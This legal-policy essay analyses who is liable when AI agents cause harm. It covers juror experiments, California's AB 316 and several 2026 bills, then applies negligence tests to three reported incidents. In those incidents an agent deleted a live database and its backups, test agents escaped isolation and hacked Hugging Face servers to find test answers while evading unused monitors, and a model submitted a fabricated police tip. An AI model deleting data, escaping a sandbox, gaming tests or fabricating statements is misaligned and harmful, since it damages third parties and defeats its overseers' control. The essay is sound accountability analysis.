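When the user ordered the crime, participants held the user mainly responsible, even though the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the method, responsibility shifted to the AI, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Blame followed the same pattern. In a version with the roles reversed, an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack accounts. Participants rated the person at about 92, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same decision.

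The fourth experiment is the most relevant to lawsuits because it added the developer. In the first version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway. In the second, the user asked only for money and left the system unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants in the second version rated the developer about as much a cause of the harm as the AI, although the AI had done the hacking. Adding the developer significantly lowered the user's causal rating in that version but barely changed the AI's. Participants also judged the developer similarly whether it had ignored test results or never run the tests, so a company has little reason to expect jurors to excuse it for not knowing the risks.

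The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the story where the user asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25. A lawyer for the bookkeeping firm could therefore walk the jury through every component between the office manager's instruction and the deletion. The developer's lawyer would prefer a shorter account that focuses on the vague instruction.

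These scores are a poor basis for predicting verdicts. The stories involved deliberate hacking, while most disputes about agents will concern carelessness. Participants answered alone, without evidence, legal instructions or other jurors. They rated each party separately, so the scores are not shares of fault and need not add up to 100. A jury can assign fault to a person who is not a defendant, as one did with McGee, but the AI system cannot take a share of the liability. Jurors who think the AI was the main cause would have to assign its share to the people and companies around it. The fourth experiment suggests that the developer would receive much of that share, but Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants to divide it.

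## Laws and bills that remove or keep the defence

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from pleading that the AI acted on its own, though jurors may want to blame the AI system itself. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which passed its final votes 38–0 in the state senate and 78–0 in the assembly. Most other measures on the subject are still bills or drafts. They differ mainly on whether a company that took reasonable care should have to pay.

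### California's AB 316

FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the law, which is one short section. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly did the harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore covers the developer, the software company and the bookkeeping firm.

Defendants can still raise any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and offer evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

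*AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that June, found no example of a defendant succeeding with the forbidden argument, but it cited one attempt, from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's real policy required him to apply before flying, and it refused to pay. It argued in effect to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

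In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt also had to prove a lack of reasonable care, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Under AB 316, a claimant in California must still prove the same lack of care.

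Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that a court might read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still contest it. The final law goes further by protecting the three kinds of evidence the groups listed. That wording probably dates from 2 September 2025, because LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows only one amendment after the June analysis. The governor signed the bill on 13 October.

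### Whether "nobody could have foreseen it" survives

A defendant in California can still argue that an extraordinary flood caused the loss, that a hacker used an unknown flaw, or that no careful company would have expected this kind of harm. The bookkeeping firm's software supplier could show a jury its test results as evidence that it had no reason to expect deletions, but it could not argue that it escapes liability because the agent itself chose to delete the folder.

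Those arguments are hard to separate. Karnow's claim that a machine's misjudgment can be a superseding cause depends on the misjudgment being unforeseeable. A defence lawyer could present nearly all the same evidence as an argument about foreseeability, without using the word "autonomous". AB 316 therefore removes the name of the defence more than the facts that support it. California's highest court did much the same to the plea of unavoidable accident in *Butigan*, the stalled taxi case.

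The word "entity" might cause trouble, since Air Canada used it to describe its chatbot. A defendant could ask the jury to assign, say, 40 per cent of the fault to the agent as another "entity", which would reduce what the humans owe, just as the banned defence would. A court would very likely refuse, because otherwise the second half of the law would undo the first. Defendants can still blame other people, and in the bookkeeping case the three companies would no doubt blame one another.

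AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the machine caused the harm on its own, but they can still use the older defence that nobody was careless. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. If all three companies took reasonable care, the customer still bears the loss.

### The White House prefers lawsuits

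The Trump administration has resisted new federal safety rules and favours liability under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, takes the same view. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

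The policy depends on victims being able to win in court. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent breaks into a system without being asked to. Weil warned, in remarks to Bloomberg quoted by Stanciuc, that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, said it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

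On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. The warning may make companies more careful, but it doesn't give an injured person a claim.

Congress could create the missing claims or remove existing ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft of September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, the override might cancel California's AB 316, which concerns only AI, but leave the state's general negligence law in place.

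### Bills that start from fault

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in the autumn of 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would confirm that criminal hacking penalties apply to both. Roll Call described the bill as forthcoming on 1 October, but later that day Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it.

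Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer that never thought to test its agent for hacking might be negligent without being reckless. Stanciuc describes a lower bar, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Under either standard, a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would not pay. The bill concerns hacking, so it would not help the bookkeeping customer.

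Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act is much broader. He and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) named a law on intimate images as the main federal AI statute so far.

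The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would make a developer liable on any of four grounds:

- it failed to take reasonable care over the design
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions and warnings
- the product did not live up to an express promise
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse

The fourth ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill is therefore only partly fault-based, although its first two grounds, which have the most detailed rules, are about carelessness.

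The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a developer could not tell the bookkeeping customer that it never designed the agent to confuse live folders with duplicates. It could still argue that the danger was unforeseeable. To prove careless design, a claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the rule on warnings has a similar limit. The strict ground has no such wording, but the bill doesn't explain how courts should decide whether an agent is "unreasonably dangerous". If judges compare the agent with a safer design, the developer's precautions will still matter.

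The bill also contains an inference of defect, modelled closely on section 3 of the *Restatement* on product liability. Like that rule, it does not apply if the incident was "solely" the result of causes other than a defect. The power cut in the earlier lightning example would not block the inference, because it only helped to cause the deletion. But the bill attaches the inference to claims of careless design, where the claimant must also prove a lack of reasonable care. A customer who did not have to identify the flaw could still lose because the developer had tested thoroughly. The inference would do more good if it applied to the bill's strict liability ground.

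The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury. This may be the most valuable part of the bill for the bookkeeping customer, because it would remove the doubts about pure economic loss. If the customer is a company, however, it might still be unable to sue, because the bill gives that right to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The headings refer to harm to a "business", so the omission of companies may be a drafting mistake.

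The bill would also change who is liable. It defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes or substantially modifies an AI system, which would cover both the software company and the company that built the model. The bookkeeping firm would be a "deployer", liable only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach. A vague instruction to tidy a drive is neither modification nor intentional misuse, so the customer would have to use state law to recover anything from the firm for the office manager's carelessness. The bill also bars developers from using contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably, so the software company's cap of one month's fees might not hold.

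A more recent Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would expose developers to the same types of claim, based on negligence, strict liability and broken promises, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The draft had not been formally introduced when the law firm wrote about it.

### Proposals for strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. She published this discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The bookkeeping customer is a third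 party who may have no careless company to sue, and such a rule is aimed at almost exactly that problem.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would remove the defence most thoroughly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill, a text offered to state legislators that has no force until a state enacts it. The bill would declare the development of the most capable models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. They could not plead that a model acted autonomously or that it "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

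AB 316, the Californian law, has no equivalent of that last phrase, and a company can present the unexpectedness of an agent's behaviour as evidence that the company was not careless. Such evidence would be irrelevant under the ARCH Act, because liability would not depend on carelessness.

The price of this severity is a narrow scope. The Act would apply only if a model caused at least one of the following:

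- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or from the same developer's models over twelve months. Property damage is also added up over twelve months. Deployers and users would owe nothing under the Act, though other laws would still apply to them.

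The Act lists no exception for acts of God, so in that respect it is harsher than the Superfund statute, which excuses a defendant if a natural event was the sole cause. A developer could still argue that the exception applies. The Act calls AI development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and judges have sometimes read an act of God exception into strict liability, as in *Nichols v Marsland*, the ornamental lakes case. The better answer is that the Act covers "all" catastrophic harm a model causes, but a legislature could remove the doubt by expressly ruling out the exception.

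Natural events could also defeat a claim by reducing the number of deaths attributed to the system. Suppose a navigation agent misreads a flood warning and sends drivers into a valley, where 120 people drown. If the flood would have killed 40 of them whichever road they took, the agent caused 80 deaths, which is below the threshold. Unless the same developer's models did enough other harm that year, the Act would not apply, and the 80 families would have to prove negligence. If the flood would have killed only 15 anyway, the agent caused 105 deaths, and the developer would be liable for all of them without proof of fault. It seems hard to justify making one family's compensation depend on how many strangers died, though any rule limited to catastrophes needs a threshold.

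The Act also partly restores foreseeability where developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or alter it. For these releases, it refers to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years. A court might read this as an extra rule that extends liability to altered copies. It might instead read it as a limit on liability, which would leave a developer that gave up control of its model with a defence that more cautious competitors lacked.

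For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute offers a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which is based on defects. It would treat the most capable models as products, bar the same pleas, and attribute a harmful output to the model whether or not anyone foresaw it. The claimant would still have to prove a defect, so a careful developer would be more likely to escape liability than under the ARCH Act. When deciding whether a model is defective, courts would consider whether people could realistically use its controls. An impractical safeguard would not rule out a finding of defect, which would help the office manager who had to approve 200 actions a day. Developers would have to keep their logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

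### Bills that protect developers

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI has supported, would do roughly the opposite of the ARCH Act for similar disasters. The bill would exempt developers of frontier models from liability for very large harms if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency documents.

The Illinois bill goes well beyond keeping the defence of unavoidable accident. If the developer of the navigation agent had carelessly skipped an inexpensive test that would have caught the error, ordinary law would make it pay the families. Under the bill, the families would have to show that the developer knew of the danger and ignored it. Publishing a safety plan is useful, but it doesn't show that the company followed the plan.

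Other protective proposals are milder. California's bill SB 813 would have created a rebuttable presumption against liability for AI certified by a private body that the state's attorney general had designated. It was before a senate committee in June 2025. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states have proposed safe harbours for companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, while bills in Illinois and New York would treat AI as a product.

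Companies benefit from a safe harbour because they know in advance what counts as reasonable care, but the written standard can become outdated within months as the technology changes. A rebuttable presumption deals with this problem better than complete protection does, because a claimant can still show that a certified company ignored an obvious danger.

### The directive the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to run alongside the new rules on defective products. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made the rest of the case easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. For example, if the bookkeeping customer had shown that the software company broke a relevant duty by leaving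 out the confirmation prompt, a court might have presumed that the omission led to the deletion.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses lost more than consumers, who can still use the presumptions in the Product Liability Directive. If an agent erases a European company's accounts, the company must rely on its contracts and national law.

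### The case for making careful developers pay

Much of the argument for strict liability is about evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the records of how they designed, trained and tested their models. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, although he thought the common law was flexible enough to handle many new situations.

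Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. Less drastic remedies, such as compulsory disclosure and adverse inferences from missing logs, also solve most of the evidence problem without holding a careful company liable.

They work least well for small claims. Suppose it would cost $60,000 in expert evidence to prove a developer careless, and $5,000 to prove that the agent deleted the folder. Where each side pays its own costs, as is usual in America, a $50,000 loss would be worth suing over under strict liability but not under a negligence rule, however careless the developer had been. The evidence argument is therefore strongest for ordinary losses like the bookkeeping customer's, but the ARCH Act applies it to catastrophes,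 where hundreds of families can share the cost of experts.

The institute's other main argument is that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or repair the underlying model. The complaint is fair, but a legislature can strike down those contract terms without adopting strict liability. Developers also don't control everything. The software company decided to let the agent reach the backups, and Lior thinks that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share of liability for their own choices, even if the leading developers should usually bear the main responsibility.

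Neither argument quite explains why a company should pay when better care was not worth its cost. Supporters need the activity-level objection to negligence for that, which is that careful companies ignore the harm that their care does not prevent. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that the law should treat the development of frontier AI like blasting or keeping wild animals. Whether AI is uncommon enough for that depends on which activity is meant. Using AI is now about as common as driving, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and that is the activity the ARCH Act names. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do this themselves if they regard AI as socially useful. If he is right, strict liability will have to come from legislatures.

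### The case against, and some replies

Insurance is a serious practical difficulty because losses that share a cause are much harder to insure than independent ones, even when the expected loss is the same. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, so the expected total loss is $10 million. If the accidents are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, and an insurer can plan for that. If all the losses would come from the same flaw in the same model, the insurer will on average face no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other.

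Negligence law has this problem too, since a careless developer can also injure a thousand customers at once. Strict liability makes it worse by adding the cases in which the developer was careful. The Price-Anderson Act addresses a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring American operators to carry insurance, spreading larger losses across the industry and capping the total. The ARCH Act does not require insurance. A developer with $5 billion that caused $200 billion of harm would pay its victims at most 2.5% of their losses, whatever the standard of liability.

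Opponents also fear harm to innovation. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the September 2026 hearing, Republican senators worried about falling behind China. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, says the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems, which addresses concerns about burdensome rules but not about cost.

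A better reply is that the accidents cost somebody money under either rule. In the earlier example, a careful company's agent still caused $20 of expected loss per run. If the company had to pay for that loss and added $20 to its price, customers who valued a run at more than the new price would keep buying. Strict liability would mostly discourage runs worth less than the harm they did. The reply is weaker for research tools and other systems that benefit many people besides the buyer, because the price does not reflect those benefits. As Ramakrishnan argued, a strictly liable developer may then hold back a capability that does more good than harm.

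Finally, users may take less care if somebody else always pays. The AI LEAD Act would release the bookkeeping firm from a federal claim despite its vague instruction, provided the developer could pay. The ARCH Act would exempt even careless deployers and users, though victims could still sue them in negligence. Supporters can reply that strict liability need not have this effect. If the bookkeeping firm was 30 per cent to blame, a court could make the developer pay the customer the full £40,000 and then let it recover £12,000 from the firm. The customer would be compensated and the firm would still have a reason to be careful. But the ARCH Act provides for such recovery only between developers, so a developer would have to find a right to recover from a careless deployer elsewhere in state law.

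## Applying the tests to agent incidents of 2026

Hardly any of those proposals was law when AI agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026, so an American court would decide them mainly under ordinary negligence. It could put six questions to each party in turn:

1. Would the harm have happened without this party's conduct? If so, the party is not liable, apart from special cases such as merging fires.
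2. Did the party leave out a precaution that was worth its cost? If not, it was not careless.
3. Was this kind of harm among the risks that made the omission careless?
4. Did an extraordinary human act intervene? A stranger's crime may relieve a careless company of liability, but its own agent's odd choice should not.
5. Who else was at fault, including the victim, and in what shares?
6. If nobody was at fault, does a contract or a strict liability rule make somebody pay anyway? If not, the victim bears the loss.

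The questions assume that the defendant owed the claimant a duty and that the claimant suffered a type of damage the law compensates. In the three incidents below, claimants would find it harder to establish duty and damage than to prove that somebody was careless.

### When the claimant has lost only money

In American law, the economic-loss rule limits negligence claims for pure economic loss. It does not bar claims for financial losses that follow from personal injury or damage to the claimant's own property. The rule holds companies that have a contract to the terms they agreed, and it prevents liability with no obvious limit between strangers. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) arose from a leak at an underground gas storage facility that drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb. The California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover the income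 they lost when their customers left.

One exception is *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), in which the same court let an airport restaurant sue a builder whose late work had hurt its business, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord. The builder was renovating that restaurant, so it was obvious who would lose money if the work ran late.

Courts have disagreed on whether erased data or a compromised server counts as damaged property. If it does, the claimant can usually also recover for the business lost as a result.

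### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job for the company in a test environment. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

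The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

Four companies could have prevented the loss.

| Company | What it might have done | Its best answer |
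|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model's developer | Trained the model better not to delete things without being asked | Others decided what the model could reach |
| Cursor, the coding tool's maker | Blocked destructive actions instead of only telling the model to avoid them | PocketOS left a powerful credential where the agent could find it |
| Railway, the cloud host | Limited what each credential could do, and kept backups apart from the data | Its documentation said that wiping a volume deletes the backups |
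| PocketOS, the customer | Stored the credential elsewhere, and kept a recent backup with another company | Nobody warned it that a credential made for managing web addresses could delete data |

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. The Freedom of the Press Foundation puts part of the blame on a decision to give the agent access to the live system. According to Crane, PocketOS never made that decision, because the job was confined to the test environment and nobody at the company knew what the stored credential could do. That is a fair answer about the credential, but it doesn't excuse the company's handling of backups. A company whose customers can't do business without its data should keep a recent copy somewhere else to protect against any kind of loss.

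Railway looks the most exposed to liability. Crane says that Railway's customers had been asking for narrower credentials for years, and that the day before the deletion the company was promoting a way to connect AI agents to its service. If a claimant pleads only that Railway should have required a simple confirmation step, a court might find that the step would have made no difference, because an agent can complete it by itself. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message. A waiting period before deletion became permanent would also have worked. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane within minutes that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", which is useful evidence, though he wrote it before anyone had investigated.

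The case against Cursor rests on what it knew and what it advertised. Its documentation described guardrails that could stop actions harmful to live systems. Crane says a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent ignored an instruction not to run anything. If Cursor's statements amounted to a promise, PocketOS could sue on it, and the economic-loss rule would be less of an obstacle.

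A case against Anthropic would need evidence about how it trained and tested the model, and Crane offers none. Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken. A court should give the confession little weight as an explanation, because a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, as the Law Commission warned. It is better evidence that the rules existed and that written instructions were not enough to enforce them, which weakens Cursor's position more than Anthropic's.

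The most likely finding is shared fault, with Railway carrying the largest share, PocketOS and Cursor smaller ones, and Anthropic little or nothing. Unavoidable accident is the least plausible finding because several inexpensive precautions were missing. Suppose PocketOS lost $100,000 and a jury put 50 per cent of the fault on Railway, 30 per cent on PocketOS and 20 per cent on Cursor. PocketOS would recover $70,000 at most. If PocketOS's contract capped Railway's liability at $6,000 in fees, it would recover $26,000.

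The contracts may matter more than the percentages, because PocketOS was a paying customer of both Cursor and Railway. A court would probably hold it to their terms and might not reach negligence at all. The rental firms did nothing wrong, but their contracts are with PocketOS, which could end up compensating them without recovering much from either company.

Railway's restoration of the data also reduces the claim to the lost weekend and the cost of reconstructing bookings, which was a reasonable expense while nobody knew whether the data would come back. The finding on fault could change if the records showed that PocketOS had switched off a Cursor guardrail, or that Railway had warned the company about the credential. The case against Anthropic would be stronger if other models, given the same job, reliably stopped to ask.

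### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

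Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. At that point it did not know whose agents had gained access.

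There was no outside user. OpenAI built the models, deployed them and set their tasks, so it cannot blame a deployer for granting too many permissions or an office manager for giving a vague instruction.

OpenAI's best argument is that nobody could have prevented the escape. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents combined flaws nobody had known about. Even a careful company cannot repair a flaw it doesn't know exists. OpenAI would want to compare the escape to the vat of cyanide in *Doughty*, where the danger itself was unknown.

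The paraffin lamp in *Hughes* is a closer match. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual reluctance to attack computer systems and then set them tasks that required attacks. It isolated them because they might otherwise attack somebody outside. The isolation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm, even if it did not foresee how the harm would happen.

Hugging Face could also point to several omissions by OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity had disabled an internal service, but the people handling it did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. It also kept giving the agents tasks that they had no apparent way to finish or abandon.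 The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

The omission I would expect a claimant's lawyer to lead with is the missing monitoring.

OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on much of its other work. It did not run the software on these tests, though doing so would not have spoiled them. OpenAI also left off the safeguards it gives its customers, which can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but it can say that it did so to measure what the models could do without them.

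Factual cause is slightly uncertain. OpenAI says its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it is describing the August version, which it had improved with hindsight. The July version might have missed something. A court that followed *Zuchowicz* would probably still let a jury infer causation.

Many American courts admit a company's own investigation into an incident as evidence, even though they exclude proof of later repairs. A jury would hear OpenAI's remark that the incident "should never have occurred," but the remark is not a confession of negligence.

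Hugging Face probably bears little or no fault. The agents exploited weaknesses in its systems, but some of those were unknown too, and its staff detected and stopped the intrusion themselves. The accounts of when OpenAI noticed are hard to reconcile. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In August, it dated the first alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The delay cannot have caused the original intrusion, but it supports the argument that OpenAI did too little monitoring.

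A court would therefore probably find OpenAI careless and the harm foreseeable. It is much less clear whether Hugging Face could recover its costs. Its best argument is that the agents damaged its property, since it had to rebuild machines. If a court treated the loss as purely financial, Hugging Face would need an exception, and unlike the restaurant in *J'Aire*, it was not the intended beneficiary of anything OpenAI was doing. It could reply that it was a single, direct victim, so compensating it would not lead to thousands of claims. Hugging Face's customers would have a weaker case if they lost only working time.

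No strict liability rule clearly applies. Product liability may not cover the research model that caused most of the damage, because OpenAI had not sold it, and the rule for abnormally dangerous activities concerns physical harm.

Evidence of what managers knew between late May and early July could change the finding of carelessness. If the team that saw the warning signs had good reason to think them trivial, the case against OpenAI would be weaker. Fortune notes that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July in their independent analysis.

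Hugging Face has not taken any of this to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to commit computing power to building defences, according to TechSpot. The computing power would be worth $100mn, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

### Why the hacking statute does not fit

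A person who broke into Hugging Face would expect to be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. Its central offences require intentional access to a computer without authorisation, though some of them cover damage the intruder did not intend.

Prosecutors cannot charge an agent, but they could charge OpenAI or its staff. A company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees, and no public evidence shows that any employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor would need something like a message showing that somebody knew the agents were inside another company's servers and let them continue. The May sightings are much weaker evidence than that.

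Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must prove the same intentional access, and the Act expressly bars claims under it for negligent software design.

A negligence claim does not require intent. The May sightings would matter because a careful company would have investigated them, whether or not anyone meant to harm Hugging Face. The standard of proof is also lower than in a prosecution. But the economic-loss rule applies to negligence claims, so Hugging Face may not be able to recover its losses. The hacking statute expressly covers the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, but it requires intent. The Hawley–Murphy bill would narrow this gap by making reckless design enough for liability.

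In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable for such a breach. That is true of the law in general, but this incident has only one serious candidate for liability, and the doubt is whether any existing legal claim applies to that party.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, at about 11:30 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*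 (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report.

A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, as the Associated Press's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

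Anthropic's best defence is that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic says its instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so the failure seems to be a gap in the instructions rather than disobedience by the model. An agent that performs tasks on random web pages will eventually fill in a form, and some forms go to the police, hospitals or government offices. Anthropic could easily have forbidden submissions or run the test on copies of the pages. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, so the police tip was not an isolated event.

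Most likely, Anthropic was careless but owes nobody damages. The tip cost the police almost nothing, and negligence without damage is not a tort. Even if detectives had spent a week on it, the city might have recovered nothing, because American courts generally do not let a public body charge a careless party for ordinary public services.

The answer would be different if police had relied on the tip and arrested an innocent person. Anthropic might argue that the detectives' decision was an intervening cause, but that argument should fail because the main danger of giving police a false statement is that they will act on it. Duty would be harder for the arrested person to establish. The law protects people who report crimes in good faith, and the usual claims against those who make false reports require malice or something close to it, which again means finding a human state of mind. The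 new duty that Ramakrishnan proposes would help the arrested person, since knowingly giving police false information is a crime.

The failure to stop the model would also be harder to excuse if Anthropic's logs showed it submitting forms to public bodies before 18 July. The tip sat in the logs for ten weeks, which did no harm but would have if somebody had been in a cell. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

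### Regulators and state lawsuits

Public authorities can often act without an injured claimant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 28 September, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reported that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said the humans responsible for "rogue" AI will be held accountable. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes Ferguson's position as a refusal to treat agents as independent actors, and expects responsibility to follow whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. On that approach, responsibility at PocketOS would still fall on several companies.

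Two years earlier, Ferguson had sided with a developer, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*. He dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, arguing that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have chosen to deceive people, whereas nobody outside OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. However, Ferguson's statement is a policy, not a ruling, and private companies cannot sue under the FTC's statute. Zweifel-Keegan also notes that criminal hacking law may not reach as far as consumer protection law.

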